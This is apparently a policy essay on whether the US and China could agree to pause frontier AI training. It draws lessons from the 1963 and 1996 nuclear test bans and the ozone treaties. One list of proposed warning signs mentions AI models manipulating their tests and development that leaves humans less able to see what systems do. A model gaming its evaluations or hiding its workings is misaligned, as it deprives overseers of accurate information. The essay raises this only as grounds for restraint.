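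An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still thought the steps important because working groups could keep problems from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The incident channel could help with a pause in one way, since officials who report accidents to each other would learn which kinds of AI behaviour worry the other side. But it would not expose a training run that one side wanted to hide, because it relies on each side to report voluntarily.

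In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries were still setting up the channel. The Russian state outlet Sputnik covered the speech on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the tone was warm, with a brief hug at the airport, but that the disputes over AI chips remained. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

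The clearest result on AI concerned its military use. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the agreement Xi reached with Biden in Lima in November 2024, the starting point for China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. That agreement required human control only over the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The new pledge would be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds still counts as involved. It also applies to how armed forces use finished models, so it does not restrict training.

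The "minimum guardrails" from the same meeting are even less definite. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and its headline calls this an agreement, but Trump's words describe only a shared opinion. Bessent's account of the meeting, as Reuters reported it, does not mention guardrails. Trump also said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

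### What the two governments want

The American position is that safety talks and competition can go on side by side. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he alleged attackers were using in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, a pause that let China catch up would itself be dangerous, and Trump has rejected the companies' calls for a pause on roughly those grounds.

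Xi's language is more favorable to control, but neither his statements nor his government's commit China to stopping anything. In Washington he spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". After the visit, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese government described the dialogue as an "important pathway", and Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that it was willing to continue.

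Foreign Minister Wang Yi's explanation of the principle of fairness, which the two presidents had endorsed for the whole relationship, may be more informative. He said it meant not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages". If taken seriously, that rules out the simplest kind of pause. Washington might accept a treaty that froze training at today's level, but Beijing would be agreeing to second place, because the treaty would leave American companies about seven months ahead, with most of the world's AI chips, for as long as it lasted.

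Chinese commentators also distrust American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they believed Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected further curbs on Chinese AI whatever happened. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

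### Amodei's offer and China's replies

The most prominent American supporter of a joint pause is a chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, rather than a government official. On 12 September he published an essay arguing that the AI industry had to slow itself down. He proposed action first inside companies, then between companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay.

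The same essay argued that Washington should stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. It also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. China's commerce ministry replied within two days, calling the plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

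The reply was predictable, because from Beijing the essay reads as a plan for American companies to slow down a little while the US government slows China down a lot. Amodei's defenders can answer that the lead makes slowing down safe, since a company that is far ahead can wait without being overtaken. This is reasonable advice to Washington, but it gives China no reason to join. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which makes the argument easier for Beijing to dismiss.

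On 6 December Amodei made the offer more directly. He said that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China, the world should do it (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last long, but said "we should try". He did not think the American industry should pause by itself. A global pause could give researchers at least one or two extra years to work on safety, according to another Reuters report (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

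Amodei thinks a different outcome is more realistic, in which democracies adopt security rules and export controls that also hold China back, and China limits its own development because advanced AI threatens the Communist Party. Nobody would have to sign or verify anything. But his prediction relies on a guess about how the Party will weigh the danger of losing control of AI against that of falling behind the United States, which export controls increase. Either government could also speed up again at any time.

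On 8 December, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's comments. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism", for the right level of regulation to stop AI from getting out of control, and for a global framework "based on broad consensus". She neither accepted nor rejected the pause. The tone was much milder than in September, perhaps because Amodei was now offering China a place in the agreement, though a different ministry was also answering a different question. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) has an accurate headline, but China could support a framework for years without accepting a limit.

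Seeking "broad consensus" would also make a pause harder to get. It implies negotiating through the UN, where talks are slow and many governments care more about access to AI than about its dangers. If China means the phrase literally, it is asking for a process in which a two-country deal could at most be a starting point. If the phrase is only a polite way of not answering, Washington could easily find out by putting a specific proposal to Beijing in the existing dialogue.

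### Three routes to an agreement

Restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back, as Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues. A rough inequality makes this easier to think about. Let R be what a government gains from a joint stop, compared with carrying on. Let L be what it loses if it stops while the other secretly continues, and let q be the probability that the other cheats. Stopping makes sense when

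(1 − q) × R > q × L

If being overtaken is four times as bad as a joint stop is good, a government should stop only when it thinks the chance of the other side cheating is below 20%. If a joint stop would leave China permanently in second place, China may lose from it even if nobody cheats, and no amount of verification would change that.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. China has little reason to stop if it expects to catch up, but it might prefer a pause that binds both countries if it expects to fall further behind. The most obvious targets for throttling are chips and chip-making equipment, though Washington could also threaten trade more widely.

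China can restrict exports too. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to normal. By then, fear of disrupted trade had already changed American policy on chips, according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), which adds that China did not want the chips on offer. If that is right, the United States, rather than China, gave ground when the two countries last tested each other. Long restrictions on chip sales would also push Chinese companies to make their own, so the threat would weaken each year.

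A threat also needs a believable promise to end the pressure once the other side agrees. The United States tightened its chip rules in November without offering a pause, so China could reasonably conclude that it will face restrictions whatever it signs. To make Salib's approach work, the US government would have to tie specific controls to specific commitments and lift them when China complied. Congress and the next president would have to accept this, which would be difficult because US politicians compete to be tough on China.

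Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, concentrates on the risk of cheating. Wagman doubts that the two countries will agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI, and thinks they don't have to, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems. They should not negotiate a permanent speed limit. They should agree on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards. The signs could include:

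- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- development methods that leave humans less able to see what the systems are doing

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side is better off complying. Easier detection and more serious consequences would both lower q. Early detection would also lower L, because the side that had complied could resume its own work before it had lost much.

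This is a better basis for talks than shared values, but most of the warning signs are visible only from inside a company. Although a foreign government can watch for new data centres and chip purchases, it can't easily see how much research a rival's models are doing or whether they tried to cheat on a test. The pact doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, but it does require inspectors with access to this information. China is unwilling to let outsiders near its models and training processes, and American companies would not want Chinese inspectors.

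The warning signs would also appear first in the country that is ahead. If only that country has to pause, the United States stops while China catches up, which Washington would refuse. If both have to pause, Beijing must halt its companies because of something that happened in California, quite possibly based on an American laboratory's report. Negotiators could avoid this problem by choosing warning signs that both sides can observe, above all computing power, but the pact would then start to resemble the compute threshold it was meant to improve on.

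Penalties are another weak point. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. Listing hurts most countries because foreign banks become wary of doing business with them. It is hard to think of a comparable penalty that would deter the United States or China, apart from the other country resuming training.

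In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue for smaller steps. They think the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. Their article appeared a week before the September summit, and events since then fit it well. The governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel and made a pledge about military decisions, but they did not discuss a slowdown in any text they published. The advantage of small steps is that both governments will take them. Officials also get to know their counterparts and have to work out what they mean by words such as "incident", and any treaty would need those definitions.

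So far there is no reason to expect small steps to lead to a large one. The AI summits began with a focus on catastrophic risk and ended up producing voluntary initiatives, and a dialogue whose only task is to exchange views could go the same way. The dialogue could even do harm if leaders cited it as proof that they were dealing with the problem. Time is also short, and the two governments took four months to get from agreeing to talk to having a first conversation.

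A sensible next step would be to set the dialogue a goal specific enough that failure would be clear. For example, the two governments could agree on a list of incidents that each must report within a day, or exchange figures on their largest training runs. Neither step would limit AI, but a refusal would be useful evidence about whether a limit was possible. Steps like these would also begin to produce the information that Wagman's pact requires.

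Chinese officials may not find US–Soviet nuclear coordination a reassuring precedent. A Townhall columnist remarked to a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards it. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. In fact, the two superpowers and Britain signed the first treaty, a partial ban on nuclear tests, in August 1963, less than a year after the crisis.

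## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled its text in ten days, and it entered into force eleven weeks later. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere. Thirty years after its adoption, it has 179 ratifications and a worldwide monitoring network but is still not in force. Both treaties resemble an AI pause more than most arms control does, because they restrict how states develop a technology rather than how many weapons they own.

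### The conference of experts and the moratorium

The campaign for a test ban began with radioactive fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in March 1954. The bomb exploded with about twice the force its designers expected, and the fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The Soviet Union proposed an end to testing the next year. The two governments then argued for three years about whether a promise to stop testing should come before controls. Moscow wanted the promise first, because it thought other countries would notice any explosion anyway. President Eisenhower replied that they would notice only the largest ones.

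Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study how a test ban could be verified. They soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal a test in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder to identify, because the only long-range evidence was a seismic signal that could also come from an earthquake. To tell the two apart down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), the Western scientists wanted about 650 stations, and the Soviets offered 100. They settled on 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships, which would identify explosions down to five kilotons. Even that network would leave between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year that only an on-site inspection could resolve.

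*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account from the CIA's files, reports that the Soviet scientists gave way several times when the Western side had better data. They even accepted occasional sampling flights over Soviet territory, in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board. But the experts did not settle who would decide when to send inspectors. The West wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection.

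The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. All three nuclear powers hurried through a last series of tests, and from early November 1958 none of them tested for almost three years. The moratorium consisted of public statements with various reservations rather than a signed agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing again. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

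On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The Soviet test series was so large that it must have taken months to prepare. A US panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the research for it during the moratorium. In the same period, American laboratories could not even buy cable, because the purchase might have looked like preparation for a test. Richards and Zavales (1996) report both in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. An AI pause that covered only training runs would have the same weakness. A government could let its companies design the next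 model, test ideas on small ones and stockpile chips, then start a huge run on the day it withdrew. A rival that had kept to the spirit of the agreement and made no such preparations would restart from further behind.

### Twenty inspections or three

The treaty talks in Geneva lasted from October 1958 to January 1962 and failed mainly over inspections. In January 1959 the Americans reported that new data from tests in Nevada suggested the experts' network was much weaker than previously thought and could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton test.

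Moscow regarded foreign inspectors as spies. It had some reason to, since Eisenhower himself saw inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later gave another reason in his memoirs, which was that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The argument came down to the number of visits a year to Soviet territory:

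| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 at most |
| July 1963 | Dropped the demand for a partial ban | 0 |

By early 1963 the gap was small, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. An earlier misunderstanding had made the negotiations harder. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviets came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. When Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962, he therefore thought he was accepting an American offer, and Kennedy had to tell him there was no such offer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

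Agreeing on the number of inspections might not have been enough. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area a team could search, who would serve on it and which tremors would justify an inspection. A comprehensive ban probably also lacked the votes in the US Senate.

The technical pessimism behind the American demands turned out to be wrong. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that there were roughly zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that they could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do, relative to the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, so comparing the two kinds of wave usually shows whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion. Researchers worked this out at about the time the talks ended. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s monitoring met the standard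 the United States had asked for in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

Soviet scientists had correctly challenged the American earthquake figures at the time. Burr and Montford note that the Air Force's work was so secret that years passed before a review found the mistake. Research on how to verify an AI pause would be much more useful if American and Chinese scientists could check each other's results before their governments took up positions based on them.

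Another episode bears on the choice of a limit. In early 1960 the two sides came close to banning only those underground tests that registered 4.75 or more on the seismic scale. American experts related magnitude m to explosive yield Y, in kilotons, by the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

which puts the limit at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for Nevada. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock carried the signal better, the relation was closer to m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, and the limit would have been only 2.5 kilotons. A rule that looked equal would have let the Americans test bombs four times as large. A compute threshold could be unequal in a similar way, since the country with better algorithms gets a more capable model out of the same number of FLOP.

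### Ten days in Moscow

The eventual solution, in the 1963 treaty, was to leave out underground tests. Eisenhower had already offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere and oceans in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961, and in August 1962 their diplomats proposed a complete draft treaty that also covered outer space. The Soviet Union refused each time, partly because the Americans could go on testing underground. Limiting the treaty to what both sides could verify was therefore not enough to secure an agreement.

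The change was mostly political. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was close to building its own bomb. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the American envoy Averell Harriman suspected Khrushchev of wanting a popular treaty that would isolate Beijing. In Washington, 34 senators called for a partial ban at the end of May 1963, according to an account published by the IAEA. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept one.

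At a planning meeting on 13 June, Harriman was not optimistic about the Moscow talks, and some colleagues doubted that a partial ban would be worth much, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Few people in the government had known that Kennedy was arranging the talks, because he did it through private letters to Khrushchev and Macmillan.

The three delegations met on 15 July. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections on the first day, and Harriman saw no point in arguing. The negotiators then worked from the Western draft of August 1962. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw. Moscow also stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact. The delegations initialled the text on 25 July and ministers signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes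 to 19 on 24 September, and Kennedy ratified it on 7 October. It entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the talks opened.

The 1963 treaty needed only the three original parties' ratifications. France and China did not take part in the negotiations, and an eighteen-nation committee had already failed after more than a year stuck on inspections. The short final round also depended on earlier work. By July 1963 the diplomats had a usable draft, years of technical studies and a clear idea of what the other side would refuse.

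The 1963 treaty has five short articles and no inspectors, and each party relies on its own instruments to detect violations. Some of its wording would suit an AI treaty. Each party undertakes to "prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and not to take part in them elsewhere, according to the text in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. A similar clause about training runs would oblige governments to restrain private companies, including when they rent data centres abroad. The ban also covers peaceful explosions, because outsiders could not have told them from weapons tests. An exemption for medical or scientific AI models would create the same difficulty, since a general model trained for medicine can also do many other things.

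### What the partial ban achieved

Fallout dropped sharply after the 1963 treaty because the two countries with the largest programmes stopped testing in the atmosphere. A US government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. More than 120 states eventually joined the treaty, but France and China never signed it, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

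The 1963 treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Kennedy had promised to continue underground testing to get the treaty through the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, supported it on four conditions: a vigorous underground programme, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of the Soviet Union. A similar bargain in an AI treaty might let companies keep their research teams and chips ready for a restart. That would make the treaty easier to ratify, but it would also let a country that broke the treaty resume training sooner.

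With the fallout gone, the public also had less reason to demand a full ban. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, count this among the treaty's unexpected effects. An AI agreement that dealt only with the most frightening incidents could similarly reduce political pressure for a broader one.

Defenders of the partial ban can fairly argue that no better treaty was available in 1963, because Khrushchev would not accept any inspections. But part of the ban's success does not carry over to AI. Banning atmospheric tests delivered nearly all of the health benefit of a full ban, since well-contained underground tests release very little fallout. If a partial ban on AI training moved the work to places the treaty did not cover, the resulting models would be just as dangerous.

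### The complete ban and the 44 states

The UN General Assembly unanimously called for a comprehensive ban in late 1993, and talks began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that had 61 members by the end. The Cold War was over, and the United States and Russia had already stopped testing. China and France strained the talks by announcing that they needed a few more tests first.

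The negotiators gave the 1996 treaty far more verification than the 1963 one. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had proposed in 1958. Fifty of them report continuously, with a detection limit that Richards and Zavales put at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. The negotiators also settled the old question of who decides on an inspection. Any party can request one, and it goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agree, so no single state can block it.

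But the Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. India objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date and could not enter into force without India's ratification. Other governments, led by Australia, took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton signed it two weeks later (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

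The move to New York bypassed India's veto over the treaty's adoption, but the text that the Assembly adopted gave India a veto over its entry into force. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. These states took part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear reactors. The clause was meant to ensure that Britain, Russia and China would not give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. But it has no exceptions and no time limit, although India had already said that it would not sign.

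Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the 1996 treaty in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US refusal to ratify.

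The clause is hard to satisfy even if every state is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. With three states it would be 86%. In practice governments watch one another, which can make ratification by all of them even less likely, since Pakistan is unlikely to ratify before India.

A looser entry-into-force clause could have brought the 1996 treaty into force within a few years for Britain, France and dozens of other states. The United States and China would still have had to ratify it before it applied to them. The existing clause certainly prevents on-site inspections, because they cannot start until the treaty is in force.

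### A ban that states keep without being bound

Even so, states have largely observed the ban. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty, have conducted confirmed nuclear explosions since it opened for signature. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and North Korea in 2017.

Restraint on testing looks less secure than it did. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes all the signatories as compliant. The monitoring system can't fully settle the dispute, because it could miss a very small explosion and nobody can send inspectors to look. The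 system also has money problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

The fact that the 1996 ban has worked without being legally in force is weak evidence that an AI pause could do the same. By 1996 the main nuclear powers had carried out some 2,000 tests and could maintain their weapons without more, so they gave up little by stopping. AI developers, by contrast, expect each new model to be much more valuable than the last. The 1958 moratorium is a closer parallel, because the United States and the Soviet Union still had a great deal to gain from testing, and it collapsed in under three years.

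### Applying the lessons to training runs

The 1963 negotiators could drop inspections because an atmospheric explosion sends evidence across borders. A training run sends out no seismic wave and no fallout. A satellite can spot a large data centre, much as a seismometer picks up a tremor, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. (The MIRI draft tries to close this gap by monitoring the chips themselves.)

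Negotiators who wanted to copy the 1963 method could limit something more visible than training, such as the construction of very large data centres. Each side could check that by satellite, without entering the other's laboratories. Developers would then probably train in the data centres they already had, or spread a run across several smaller ones, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The limit might still slow developers down, but it would be much weaker than a pause.

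Another difference is that private companies train frontier AI. Governments ran the nuclear laboratories and could order them to stop testing. To halt AI training, Washington would need a law or some other legal power over firms that have customers, investors and lobbyists. These firms would also lose revenue by stopping, whereas nuclear tests earned none. But company employees are freer to talk to journalists and change jobs than Soviet weapons scientists were, so a secret training run at an American company might be hard to hide. Fewer outsiders would hear about one in a military laboratory.

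The US–China dialogue could start preparing now by asking a joint group of experts what each country could detect of the other's training runs, and with what kind of access. The 1958 conference took less than eight weeks but suffered because the two governments disagreed about its purpose. Moscow treated it as a formality before a treaty, while Washington wanted to learn whether a treaty was possible. A new group would need a clearer brief, and its members should leave politicians to decide how much risk of cheating is acceptable.

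An AI treaty should require ratification by as few named states as possible before it enters into force. The United States and China have to be on the list, since neither would stop without the other. Another state should be listed only if its absence would defeat the pause, because each government added out of courtesy would gain a veto.

The founders of a narrow treaty also need to decide how others can widen it. A majority of the parties, including all three original ones, must approve any amendment to the 1963 treaty. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests, and enough others agreed to force a conference in January 1991. The United States made clear it would block any amendment, and underground tests stayed legal.

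## The ozone treaties and limits tightened after signature

Efforts to widen the 1963 test ban failed, but governments repeatedly tightened the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985 set no limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of five chemicals by 1999. By 1992, its parties had replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 1996.

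### From research to phase-out

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and to wash computer chips, because they are stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counts the protocol as the first global environmental treaty about a harm that scientists had predicted but not yet demonstrated.

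The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific limits to later protocols. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", which the text did not define. The conference that adopted the convention also asked the UN Environment Programme to keep working on a protocol, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. DeSombre argues that this approach produced a stronger agreement, and sooner, than if governments had waited to negotiate until they were ready for serious cuts.

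The protocol took another two and a half years. Robert Reinstein, one of the American negotiators, described the talks in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. The United States wanted to limit each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The European Community wanted to limit only production. It exported about 40% of what it made, so under a production limit it could have cut exports to keep its home market supplied, leaving its customers abroad short. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission agreed that the only solution was to limit both production and consumption. Neither had instructions that allowed this, so they got a Swedish delegate to propose it.

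Delegates signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The limits on CFCs in developed countries then changed as follows:

| Decision | Limit on yearly CFC consumption |
|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | None |
| Montreal, September 1987 | 1986 level from mid-1989, 80% of it from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, June 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Zero by 1996 |

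The worldwide phase-out was complete by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*.

### The terms of the protocol

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the 1987 text. Under Article 16, the protocol would take effect once it had been ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The clause named no state, so no single small country could hold the treaty up, as India could with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. But it still needed most of the big users. The European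 Community and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the target date of 1 January 1989.

An AI treaty could apply the two-thirds rule to computing power instead of CFCs. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the total and China has 15%, so the treaty could take effect with the United States and ten small countries but without China. To make both countries' participation necessary, the drafters would have to set the threshold above 85%. It would be simpler to name the two countries in the treaty.

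Article 2(9), the most unusual part of the protocol, lets the parties change the size and timing of the cuts by what the text calls an adjustment. If they try for consensus and fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that they represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. In London the parties replaced this consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. The new limit binds every party six months after official notice, including those that voted against it, and needs no ratification. The parties used this procedure to turn the 50% cut into a phase-out.

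An adjustment can change limits only on chemicals the protocol already lists. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which is slower and binds only the states that ratify it. DeSombre reports that by September 1999 the protocol had 170 parties, but only 136 had ratified the London amendment of 1990, 99 the Copenhagen amendment of 1992 and 24 the Montreal amendment of 1997.

Under Article 2(4), the 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so the burden of persuasion fell on the cut's opponents.

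Article 6 required panels of experts to review the science, technology and economics starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Many of the technical experts came from the industries concerned. DeSombre cites oil and gas specialists who served on a panel about halons, fire-fighting chemicals that the protocol also covers, and then changed how their own companies fought fires. A treaty on AI would need company engineers too, since few other people know how frontier training works. But while a chemical company could make money if a panel found that its substitute worked, an AI company would make money if a panel found that it was safe to resume training, and the parties would have to consider that incentive when choosing members.

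Article 5 gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person ten extra years to comply. India still resisted joining at first because it planned to expand its CFC production, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. So in London in 1990, rich countries agreed to a fund that would cover poorer countries' extra costs of complying. They had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009.

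Article 4 restricted trade with states outside the protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also had to study a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but experts later judged such a ban impractical. Reinstein says the aim was to show countries such as South Korea, which had stayed away from the Montreal talks, that they would not profit by staying out of the protocol. A non-party that could prove it was making the same cuts could apply for an exemption. Reinstein recalls that only Colombia needed one.

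### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

No authority above states can force them to join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and complying must be in each state's own interest, given what the others do. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) sets three tests for a treaty. It must get states to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. A treaty can easily pass two of these tests by failing the third. In Barrett's view, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed all three. The United States never ratified it, and Canada ratified it, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its target.

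Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give an example with five identical countries. A country that stays out of the treaty saves 5 points. A country that joins gives up those 5 but produces a benefit of 2 for every country, including itself. Open trade with each partner is worth 3. If the treaty restricts trade, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. When *k* of the other four countries have joined, the fifth gets

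joining: 2(*k* + 1) + 3*k*

staying out: 5 + 2*k* + 3(4 − *k*)

Without the restriction, every country gets the full 12 points from trade whatever it does. The results are:

| Others that have joined | No restriction: stay out | No restriction: join | Restriction: stay out | Restriction: join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
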